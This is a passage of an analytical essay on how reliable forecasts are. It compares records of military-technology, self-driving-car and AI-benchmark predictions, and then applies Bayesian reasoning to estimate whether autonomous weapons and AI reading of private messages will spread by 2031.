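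AI surveillance is mostly information technology, so the higher accuracy figures apply better to it. An autonomous weapon combines information technology with physical machinery. Kott and Perconti put drone swarms in a category whose forecasts averaged 0.75 for accuracy, automatic guns in one that averaged 0.50, and a sensor that recognizes targets by itself in one that averaged 0.95. Forecasts about what software will be able to recognize are therefore more credible than forecasts about the complete weapon.

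### What the scores leave out

Kott and Perconti's assessors all worked for the US Army. The two researchers helped to run the Army's laboratory and had a professional interest in showing that forecasts are useful for planning research. They also settled disagreements between assessors themselves. All this may have raised the scores, although Army scientists are not always generous, and those who reviewed STAR21 gave it a grade of about C. The scores may also have been slightly lower because Kott and Perconti published their results in 2018, when the forecasts still had two years to run.

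Vague wording is a problem in every study. Kott and Perconti reduced statements such as "possible, if research succeeds" to plain predictions. Mullins used a fixed dictionary, in which "soon" and "near future" meant one to five years and "likely" meant that the event would happen, and excluded statements with "may" or "could". Those rules would have admitted Alvin Wilby's "absolute certainty in the very near future", with the same five-year limit used above, but excluded Human Rights Watch's statement that autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". The success rates therefore come from firmer predictions than many of the famous warnings.

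It can be unclear what a forecaster meant, even after looking up the words in a dictionary. RAND's experts predicted in 1964 that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", but the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so researchers assessing the forecast suspected that they were misreading it.

A larger gap is that Mullins left out 325 of the 761 usable forecasts because there was too little time or information to verify them. The overall success rate would be about 20 percent if all 325 had failed and about 63 percent if all had succeeded. The excluded forecasts probably include more failures than successes, because events that happened are more likely to be documented than events that didn't.

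Success rates can't show how often technologies arrive without being forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. The reviewers of STAR21, a 1992 Army study of future technology, did look for such cases, and the biggest was the World Wide Web, which the study had missed. A government that prepared only for threats experts had predicted would have no protection against such surprises.

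The studies also can't show how skilled the forecasters were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that few forecasters stated a probability and that hardly anyone recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. He found even Mullins' study, which he had commissioned, difficult to learn from.

Mullins compared the forecasts with random guessing, estimating that a guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that each event is certain to happen within 59 years and is equally likely in every year, but real technologies may never arrive. Under these assumptions, a guess would succeed only 7 percent of the time for a five-year forecast, whose window covers 4 of the 59 calendar years, and 32 percent for a thirty-year forecast, whose window covers 19. Muehlhauser does not find the comparison convincing. Mullins also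 concluded that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion scored 17 percent in that comparison, and the statistical test showed only that this was not clearly worse than 21 percent.

### Which figure fits which stage

Only one of the results concerns widespread adoption. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. According to Kott and Perconti, the project's own reviews found that its forecasts were typically off by one to three years when looking ten years ahead. That is impressive accuracy, but the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent. Such a threshold is also harder to apply to weapons that armies hide than to products sold openly.

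| Stage | Closest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Kott and Perconti: 0.87 for information technologies, 0.65 for physical ones | Horizons of 20 to 30 years |
| First used | Fye and colleagues: 38 to 39 percent for horizons up to ten years | Scores events of many kinds, and counts early arrivals as failures |
| Routinely used by one state | The same 38 to 39 percent, probably too high for weapons | No study scored this stage separately |
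| Widespread | TechCast: typical errors of one to three years over ten years | Covers adoption within rich countries, not the number of armed forces |

The 0.65 for physical technologies measures whether a working system existed somewhere after two or three decades. A warning that autonomous weapons will be widespread in five years allows far less time and requires at least ten users, so even 38 percent is probably too high a starting estimate. Governments mostly missed their deadlines for unmanned weapons when those deadlines required large numbers. For AI surveillance, 38 percent may be too low, because software can spread through cameras and databases that police already have.

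## Predictions about self-driving cars and about AI capabilities

Between 2012 and 2020, carmakers and technology companies repeatedly promised driverless cars years earlier than anyone could deliver them. Since early 2025, by contrast, AI models have passed many tests well before most people expected. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance use similar software but have to work outside a laboratory, so both records are relevant to judging warnings about them.

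### The promises about driverless cars

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Trials with an empty driver's seat that fall; public rides in 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Missed; sold driver assistance only |
| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced robotaxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
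| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in large numbers in big cities | 2019 | Missed; first paid driverless rides in 2022 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; a small pilot began in 2025 |

These promises are famous partly because they were bold, but a longer list of predictions fared no better. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none has come true. Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, applies a strict standard, because he does not call a taxi driverless if remote staff help it out of trouble. By a looser standard, some of what the executives predicted did happen, but late and usually at a company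 other than the one that predicted it.

Brin's prediction came closest. Five years after he spoke, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, ran cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, so he was about right on first use. The public had to wait another three years to use them, and the service did not reach many cities until 2026.

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). People who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2021 that robotaxis would never work were also wrong.

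Tesla is much further behind. Musk planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Tesla had 42 registered in all of Texas, with only about 20 running unsupervised, while Waymo had 577, according to the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*. By July Tesla had expanded to only a handful of other cities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). In September Tesla announced that its fleet had passed a million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), a distance Waymo's cars drive in California about every three days.

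### A skeptic's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every January since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He wrote, for instance, that driverless taxis would not serve ten major US cities before 2025 or 50 of the 100 largest before 2028. The first was right, since Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025. The second looks safe, since Hong reports that Waymo lists 15 more cities as "up next", which would bring it to only 30.

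Brooks has done worse at predicting how good the service would be. He expected no driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, even within one part of a city, before 2032. He admits that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he does not count it as a miss because people help the cars remotely. Yet in a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he let services with remote helpers count toward his forecast about 50 cities. If he did the same for the 2032 forecast, it would be badly wrong, though he would still have a partial defense because Waymo, rather than the passenger, often chooses the pickup point.

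He may also overestimate how much help the cars get. In January he wrote that people believed a remote worker stepped in every few miles. Hubbard's figures from California's regulator show 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. That is far less often than every few miles, though the count may leave out advice that a car received without stopping.

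"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right, because they fail only if something happens early. Brooks correctly said electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, and he now calls himself "way too optimistic". He expected a major city to close some district to human drivers by 2031, but hardly any city has considered it. So even a well-known skeptic expected some changes on the roads to come sooner than they have.

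### Forecasts of AI capabilities

The evidence on how forecasts about AI models turned out comes mainly from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares about 18 months of forecasts with results. Todd had a stake in the answer because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But he also scores his own forecasts and finds that most of the early ones underestimated the pace of progress.

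| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
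| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people on the first two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Given this record, Dario Amodei's prediction of powerful AI in "one to two years" deserves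 more weight than a superforecaster might give it, though Todd's rule has been tried only on AI models and over short horizons.

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and their forecast put the event 30 years away, but it happened in less than two. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

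He blames two errors for predicting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also underestimated small gains. On these tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so models can look hopeless a year or two before they do well.

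An earlier contest had a similar result, with an exception. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had forecasters compete to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of high school math competition problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50 percent. They also underestimated scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. But they expected software to correctly classify about 70 percent of images that someone had altered to fool it, and the best result was about 67 percent. Recognizing targets when an enemy paints decoys or drapes netting over a truck is much more like that last test than like a math exam.

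The wrong predictions in each record share a cause, as they do in the record of warnings about autonomous weapons, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Todd's forecasters were mostly wrong about a single trend, and the carmakers all underestimated the same engineering problem.

### Why a test score comes before a taxi

A benchmark is a controlled test with fixed questions, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In mathematics, one success can be enough. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each try, 500 independent tries give it a better than 99 percent chance of at least one proof, as long as a checker can recognize it. A self-driving taxi has to work reliably on every trip. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a 1 percent failure rate would mean over 5,000 failures a week.

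Waymo's real record is far better. In the third quarter it reported 201 collisions in California, counting any contact however minor, or about one for every 20,000 rides. Regulators can still decide that this isn't good enough. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The company said the freeway encounters caused no injuries or collisions, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from November 11 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, as *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026) also reports. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year for the same kind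 of mistake and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

One bad accident can end a self-driving car program. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. According to Brooks, Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, and General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024. Self-driving cars also need insurance, and insurers can't price it sensibly until they have a long record of accidents.

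A self-driving fleet also needs depots, cleaners and remote staff, and Waymo pays people about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. Nearly half the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The software could treat them as four-way stops but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A test that presents one dark traffic light at a time would not have revealed this problem.

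These requirements explain the two records better than a general habit of hype or caution does. Todd notes that the forecasters whose predictions for math scores were far too low were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades what it calls the loudest predictions, shows a similar pattern. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, the only success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions that AI would replace radiologists, write 90 percent of code and join the workforce as agents. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and some of the predicted events may still happen later.

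Revenue is harder to explain this way, because it measures real use and still beat the forecasts. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell software over the internet to people who already own computers. They need data centers, but no city has to license each new customer, and users can usually discard a bad answer. Adoption can evidently be fast when a product reaches people through equipment they already have.

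### Which record do weapons and surveillance resemble?

| Requirement | Robotaxi | Expendable attack drone | Anti-personnel weapon under legal review | Surveillance system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the user can tolerate | Very few | Many misses | Very few attacks on the wrong people | Many, if officers check the alerts |
| Who gives permission | Outside regulators | Commanders | Government lawyers and senior officials | Police chiefs or agencies, subject to courts |
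| Who bears the cost of errors | The company and its insurers | Civilians, and sometimes the army's own troops | Civilians, and a state that must answer for them | People whom the system wrongly flags |
| New equipment | Cars, depots, remote staff | A new drone for every attack | The same, plus long trials | Mainly software |
| Closer record | | AI capabilities for first use; cars for wide spread | Cars | AI capabilities |

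An expendable attack drone only has to succeed often enough to be worth its price. If it misses a truck, the army loses a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and can send another. Better recognition software can therefore reach the front soon after it works in a test, which is roughly what happened in Ukraine. A forecaster who considered only the history of robotaxis would predict first use too late. Widespread use also requires money, factories and regular retraining of the software, so a better benchmark score is not enough to predict it.

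Remote help makes the comparison with cars less favorable to the drone. A Waymo can stop and get help from a person when its software can't handle a situation, but a drone whose radio link is jammed has to operate without help. And just as one power failure disrupted many taxis, one new decoy could defeat every drone that runs the same software.

Under legal review, an autonomous weapon that hunts people is harder to approve than a self-driving taxi. Parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and some other states conduct similar reviews as a matter of policy. Reviewers would want to know how often an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian, a medic or a surrendering soldier for a fighter. Waymo gathers evidence about its cars' mistakes over tens of millions of miles a quarter, on the streets where they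 operate. A peacetime army can't gather similar evidence because it isn't carrying out attacks, and volunteers on a test range don't behave like frightened people in a village. Long delays are therefore likely wherever officials take the review seriously.

The reviewers, however, work for the government that wants the weapon. California's regulators had no stake in Waymo's success, whereas a defense ministry can waive its own policy, as the Pentagon's directive allows senior officials to do. Robotaxis took years to get permission, but autonomous weapons could get it within days of a war starting.

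The record of benchmark forecasts applies most closely to surveillance. Comparing two photographs is nearly the same task in a laboratory as in a police station, and a police force may find the software useful even if it identifies only one wanted person in ten. Software that reads private messages does the kind of work at which language models have improved faster than forecast, so predictions about it are more likely to be too late than too early where the state already holds the data. The European Union's limits on live facial recognition show that legal restrictions can still delay surveillance technology for years, as a freeway ban can delay self-driving cars.

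### Armies accept failures that regulators would not

Defenders of five-year warnings can reasonably object that the history of self-driving cars is irrelevant to weapons, because generals may tolerate more errors than traffic regulators do. If an autonomous drone attacked the wrong target on one flight in 20, it would err 1,000 times as often as Waymo's cars touch something. At the V2U's estimated 30 to 50 flights a day, that would mean about two mistaken attacks daily, which an army short of pilots might accept.

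Militaries can use a weapon on a large scale even if no civilian regulator would license it. Germany fired 3,172 V-2 rockets in about eight months of 1944 and 1945, 1,358 of them at London, by Brooks's figures, although the V-2 was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Brooks usually expects new technology to spread slowly. He writes that outside events mostly cause delays, but that a bad enough one can speed things up.

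But soldiers stop using a drone that attacks them, even if they tolerate one that wastes money by diving into an empty field. That mistake is easy to make where the two sides' trenches are a few hundred meters apart and both use similar vehicles. Commanders can reduce the risk by sending autonomous drones only into areas with no friendly troops, but this also limits how useful the drones are.

The objection also removes only some of the obstacles in the table. An army that doesn't care about errors still needs factories and trained units, and its opponent will be trying to make its software fail, a problem that self-driving taxis don't have. So the objection is strongest for a state already at war, or for an armed group with few scruples and a supplier. It is weaker for the nine or ten further users that would make these weapons widespread, most of which would be at peace when they decided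 whether to adopt them.

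## How to combine a base rate with a new warning

The records of driverless cars and AI models pull a forecast in opposite directions. To judge a new five-year warning, a forecaster has to turn such records into a starting probability and then adjust it for the facts of the case. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the event, the stage of spread and the deadline so precisely that two strangers would later agree on the score.
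2. Choose one or more reference classes.
3. Take a starting probability from each class.
4. Adjust it for evidence specific to the case.
5. Report a range as well as a best estimate.

### Bayes' rule

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 38 percent means odds of 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61. The rule is then a single multiplication:

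new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the predicted event is coming than if it is not. Suppose 60 percent of weapons that spread by the deadline have had confirmed use in the field by this stage, compared with 20 percent of those that don't. The ratio for confirmed use is then 3. Multiplying starting odds of about 0.61 by 3 gives about 1.84. Dividing 1.84 by 2.84 (the odds plus one) converts the odds to a probability of 65 percent.

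| Starting probability | Origin | With a likelihood ratio of 3 | With a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | Illustrative, for a demanding prediction | 35 percent | 64 percent |
| 38 percent | Fye and colleagues: forecasts up to ten years ahead | 65 percent | 86 percent |
| 65 percent | Kott and Perconti: physical military technologies | 85 percent | 95 percent |

The 15 percent figure does not come from a study. The other two figures come from published studies that used different tests. Fye and colleagues scored timing, while Kott and Perconti scored only whether a working system existed.

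The choice of reference class matters more than the update. A likelihood ratio of 3 adds 20 to 27 percentage points, while the choice of starting figure makes a difference of 50 points. Someone who starts at 15 percent needs evidence with a ratio of about 10 to reach the 65 percent that someone else starts with. The ratio of 3 is also a judgment, because nobody seems to have measured how often field use comes before wide adoption.

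### Choosing the reference class

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of past cases from a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long they still needed, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this when he made his own guess, which was in line with everyone else's. The book took another eight years, and the education ministry never used it.

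Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's approach the inside view because it relied on the details of one project. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. Kahneman admits that the outside view's accuracy here was a fluke and proves nothing. He argues more generally that if the similar cases are well chosen, their base rate gives a sensible first estimate, which a forecaster should then adjust.

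Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that an hour of training made the project's volunteers more accurate in all four years. Of the principles the training taught, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. But the volunteers reported their own methods, and most of the questions were about events less than a year away.

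A forecaster can also pick a reference class to suit a conclusion. Tetlock and colleagues give an example from their own work in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and again in 1997, they asked whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions, or 12 percent. The researchers had listed only plausible candidates, and they point out that including all 200 or so countries would have lowered the base rate; it would have been about 1 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for judging Iran, because countries like Iceland and Fiji are poor comparisons.

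The base rate also has to cover the same number of years as the warning. If the risk is the same every year, a 12 percent chance over 25 years is about a 2.5 percent chance over five.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recommended the outside view in his review of the tournament, later decided that the term was doing more harm than good. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he complains that people use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, or dismissing whatever sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. He argues that a real reference class needs a decent sample and a close match to the case being forecast, and that anything looser is an analogy. By that standard, driverless cars are an analogy for autonomous weapons, so they can suggest what might cause delays but can't supply a base rate.

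A forecaster can make cheating harder by choosing the reference classes before looking up their success rates, matching them to the stage in question, and publishing the result for each class. A wide gap between the results shows that past cases give little guidance.

A base rate is only a starting point. In the nuclear study, specialists clearly beat the base rates over 10 and 25 years, even though Tetlock and colleagues had calculated those rates with hindsight. The specialists' knowledge of particular countries evidently helped.

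### Counting a warning twice

The 38 percent is a success rate for published predictions, so it already takes into account that someone predicted the event. Raising it because an expert has issued a warning counts the warning twice. The estimate should change only in response to evidence that distinguishes this warning from the average prediction in the class. Use in the field may be such evidence, but it is weaker if many of the technologies in the sample were also in use at the time of the prediction.

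The nuclear forecasts show how large the error from counting the same warning twice can be. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50 percent, the event happened in about 8 percent of the specialists' forecasts. When they put the chance above 50 percent, it happened in 51 of 66 cases, or 77 percent. The counts that Tetlock and colleagues published show that the specialists gave such a high forecast in 51 of the 69 cases in which the event happened and 15 of the 789 in which it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 39. Applying that ratio to the 8 percent base rate gives 77 percent, which matches the observed rate. Applying it again to the 77 percent gives 99 percent, although there is no new evidence.

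For non-specialists the ratio was about 19. Both numbers are much too high to apply to a public warning. The forecasters had to judge every candidate on the list, so they also said "no" many times, whereas campaigners and executives choose what to warn about. Some of the forecasters' comparisons were also easy, such as Pakistan with Sweden, and all the hits came from just three countries. If someone would issue the same warning whether or not the event was coming, the warning's likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

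### Many warners with one source

Five warnings should raise the probability much more than one does if each rests on separate evidence. Suppose each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means it doubles the odds, and the starting probability is 15 percent, from a base rate that doesn't already account for warnings. One warning raises the probability to 26 percent. Five independent warnings multiply the odds by 32 and raise it to 85 percent. If four of the five people are repeating what the first one said, the probability is still 26 percent.

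*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes the same two extremes. Any number of identical experts are no more accurate than one, while many independent experts together provide nearly perfect information. Most real groups fall in between. If *n* sources all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. Five warners with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7, which raises the 15 percent to 36 percent.

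However many sources there are, they count as at most 1/*r* independent sources, where *r* is the correlation between them. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which 100 trials and 1,000 trials both count as about ten independent trials. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). The more than 34,000 people who signed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons all endorsed the same text. If the correlation between their judgments were 0.5, they would together count as about two independent experts.

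Agreement among forecasters is most informative when they rely on different evidence. If a vision researcher, a procurement officer and an arms dealer each estimate 60 percent from facts the others lack, the combined estimate should be higher than 60 percent. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that this adjustment should grow with the number and diversity of the forecasters, and shrink when they collaborate or share resources.

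A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through an expert's warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90 percent of the time it is on, so the sidewalk is slippery 9 percent of the time at night. Someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the sidewalk from hearing that it is night. Similarly, a forecaster who has already considered the parts inside Russia's captured V2U drones should give little extra weight to an expert whose warning rests on those drones. Yudkowsky still gives the expert some weight, because a good expert is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side.

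News reports that repeat the same source also add little independent evidence. Most of the many stories about the Zaporizhzhia strike relayed the same *New York Times* investigation, so together they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

### The same warning every year

Suppose someone warns every year from 2010 to 2025 that an event will happen "within five years", and it happens in 2026. The five warnings from 2021 to 2025 are right and the eleven before them are wrong, a success rate of 31 percent. But nobody can calculate that rate until the event happens. The warner looks least credible at the end of 2025, when eleven warnings have expired and failed and the other five are still pending.

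Those eleven failed warnings overlap, so they are weaker evidence than eleven separate mistakes would be. Together they show only that the event did not happen in 16 years. The implications depend on whether the risk was steady or rising.

The first case is a risk that stays the same every year. Suppose a warner puts the chance of the event at 10 percent a year, a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, and in 2010 both seem equally likely to be right. The chance of the event within five years is then 23 percent, the average of their two forecasts. Sixteen years without the event are about 4.6 times as probable if the skeptic is right, so the probability that the warner is right falls from 50 to 18 percent. The five-year chance falls to 11 percent, so the false alarms have roughly halved the estimate but not reduced it to zero.

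Earlier failed warnings matter much less if the risk is rising. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then 250, then 500. Each dose turns out to be harmless, so the patient ignores the next warning and dies after taking 1,000. The danger grows with the dose, so the patient could not infer from the small doses that a large one was safe. The essay contrasts this with a pundit who announces before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so repeated failure should count against the pundit.

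How much a failed warning should count against the warner depends on the probability they gave. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, one that the risk is 2 percent per occasion and one that it is zero. After three occasions on which nothing happens, the first theory has a 48.5 percent chance of being right. If it had put the risk at 90 percent, its chance would be only about 0.1 percent. People who say "certain" or "inevitable" should therefore lose credibility much faster when they are wrong than people who say "one in fifty."

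Autonomous weapons fit the drug example at the early stages, because vision software and cheap chips improve every year. The comparison is weaker for widespread use, which also depends on wars between armies that can jam each other. Such wars need not become more likely each year.

A person who has repeated the same warning for 16 years also provides no new information by repeating it again, even if this time it is true. A change in the warning would be informative. If that person had put the probability at 10 percent every year up to 2020 and at 50 percent in 2021, it would be worth asking what caused the increase.

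### When the old class no longer fits

A forecaster can reasonably abandon an old reference class after identifying the obstacle that made earlier predictions fail and showing that it is gone. For example, neural networks sharply reduced the share of matches that facial recognition software missed, so earlier failures caused by poor matching were of little use in predicting what would happen next.

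A warner could have said "this time is different" in any previous year, so the claim alone is not enough. It helps to ask for a measurement, such as an error rate, a price or a number of units delivered, and to check whether it changed when the warner says it did.

War has removed many of the obstacles to autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Russia but not elsewhere. The record of peacetime programs is therefore a poor guide to what those two countries will do, though it is still a good guide to what a country at peace will do. A forecast about ten users needs base rates from both wartime and peacetime programs.

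A forecaster who changes the reference class because of some evidence can't also use that evidence to adjust the new base rate. If drone attacks in Ukraine are the reason for starting at 38 percent instead of 15, using them again to multiply the odds by 3 would count them twice.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some warnings don't come true because people act on them. Suppose an expert correctly warns that an event has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts, and governments respond with measures that cut the chance to 20 percent. Four times out of five, the event won't happen, so anyone who scores such warnings only by whether the event happened will count most of them as wrong, even though every one was accurate. This is probably part of the reason President Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of nuclear weapons didn't come true.

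The remedy is to estimate the chance of the event if governments do no more than they are doing now. That chance can be high even when the overall chance is low, and it is more useful for deciding whether to act.

Scoring a conditional prediction after governments have acted requires guessing what would have happened if they hadn't. Tetlock's team tried something similar when they asked colleagues which countries could plausibly have become nuclear powers by 2022 but did not. Only Iran seemed at least moderately plausible. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb slightly widened the specialists' lead over non-specialists. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya narrowed the lead but did not remove it. The specialists' advantage therefore didn't depend on one near miss, though this doesn't show that anyone's warning stopped Iran.

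When a predicted event doesn't happen, forecasters can claim that their warning prevented it, but that claim needs evidence. Someone must have acted after the warning, and the action must have blocked a step that the event required. South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear programs meet that standard, because American pressure helped to stop them. The case is much weaker for autonomous weapons. No treaty restricts them, and campaigners are not known to have stopped any state that was about to field weapons that hunt people. The campaign may have made some armies more cautious, but that would explain at most part of the delay. Warnings can also speed up a weapon's arrival, if a government reads that its rivals will soon have one and hurries to build its own.

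### Ten users of autonomous weapons by the end of 2031

The two questions drawn from Dario Amodei's essay can serve as a test, with the deadline moved to the end of 2031 to allow five full years. The weapons question is whether, by then, at least ten states or armed groups will routinely use autonomous weapons that hunt people.

No reference class fits well. Fye and colleagues' 38 percent is too high for an event that needs ten separate users, and governments mostly missed their own deadlines for large numbers of unmanned weapons. The spread of armed drones supports a higher probability, since they went from three states to ten in about five years after 2010, but many of those states owned them without using them. A starting probability of 15 percent seems reasonable, and anything from 5 to 25 percent would be defensible.

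The main evidence specific to this case, Russia's V2U and the Ukrainian trials, shows that the weapons work well enough for an army to keep sending them. But one or two users at war are only weak evidence of what eight or nine others will do, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is more appropriate than 3. That gives the warning roughly a one in four chance (26 percent) of coming true. The lowest starting figure with a ratio of 1.5 gives 7 percent, and the highest with a ratio of 3 gives 50 percent.

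The same evidence counts for far more when the question is about an earlier stage of the weapons' spread, such as whether at least one state will clearly be using them as normal equipment by 2031. Dozens of V2U attacks a day would nearly settle that question. A likelihood ratio of 10 would be reasonable and would raise a starting estimate of 38 percent to 86 percent.

### A government that reads its residents' messages by the end of 2031

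The surveillance question is whether at least one government will routinely use language models to read most of its residents' private messages by the same date. A fair starting figure is 38 percent. Forecasts of information technology have done better than average, and Kott and Perconti found an accuracy of 0.81 for systems that interpret information and help commanders decide, so 60 percent would be defensible. But "most of its residents" is a demanding condition, and China probably never completed its national camera network, which is a reason to consider figures as low as 20 percent.

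This prediction differs from an average one because language models can already read a city's messages cheaply and some governments control the platforms that carry them. Surveillance systems that do this are also reported to be under development, though there are no reports of one in routine use. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that the prediction comes true is 65 percent. Pairing the lowest starting figure with a ratio of 2 and the highest with a ratio of 4 gives a range from 33 to 86 percent.

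The chance that outsiders can prove it happened is lower than the 65 percent chance that it happens. If a secret program of this kind had an even chance of becoming public by the deadline, the chance that a careful scorer could mark the prediction as correct would be only about one in three.

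## When an uncertain warning justifies acting now

If the 26 percent estimate is right, autonomous weapons will probably not spread as predicted by the end of 2031, but that alone is a poor reason for a government to wait. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this kind of decision, developed for people such as fruit growers, who must choose whether to pay for frost protection when frost is possible but not certain.

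### The cost-loss rule

The rule is to act if

probability × share of the harm prevented × loss > cost

Suppose protection costs 1 unit of money and a frost would destroy fruit worth 20. If the protection always works, the grower should buy it whenever the chance of frost is above 1/20, or 5 percent. If it saves only a quarter of the fruit, it prevents a loss of 5, so the threshold rises to 1/5, or 20 percent.

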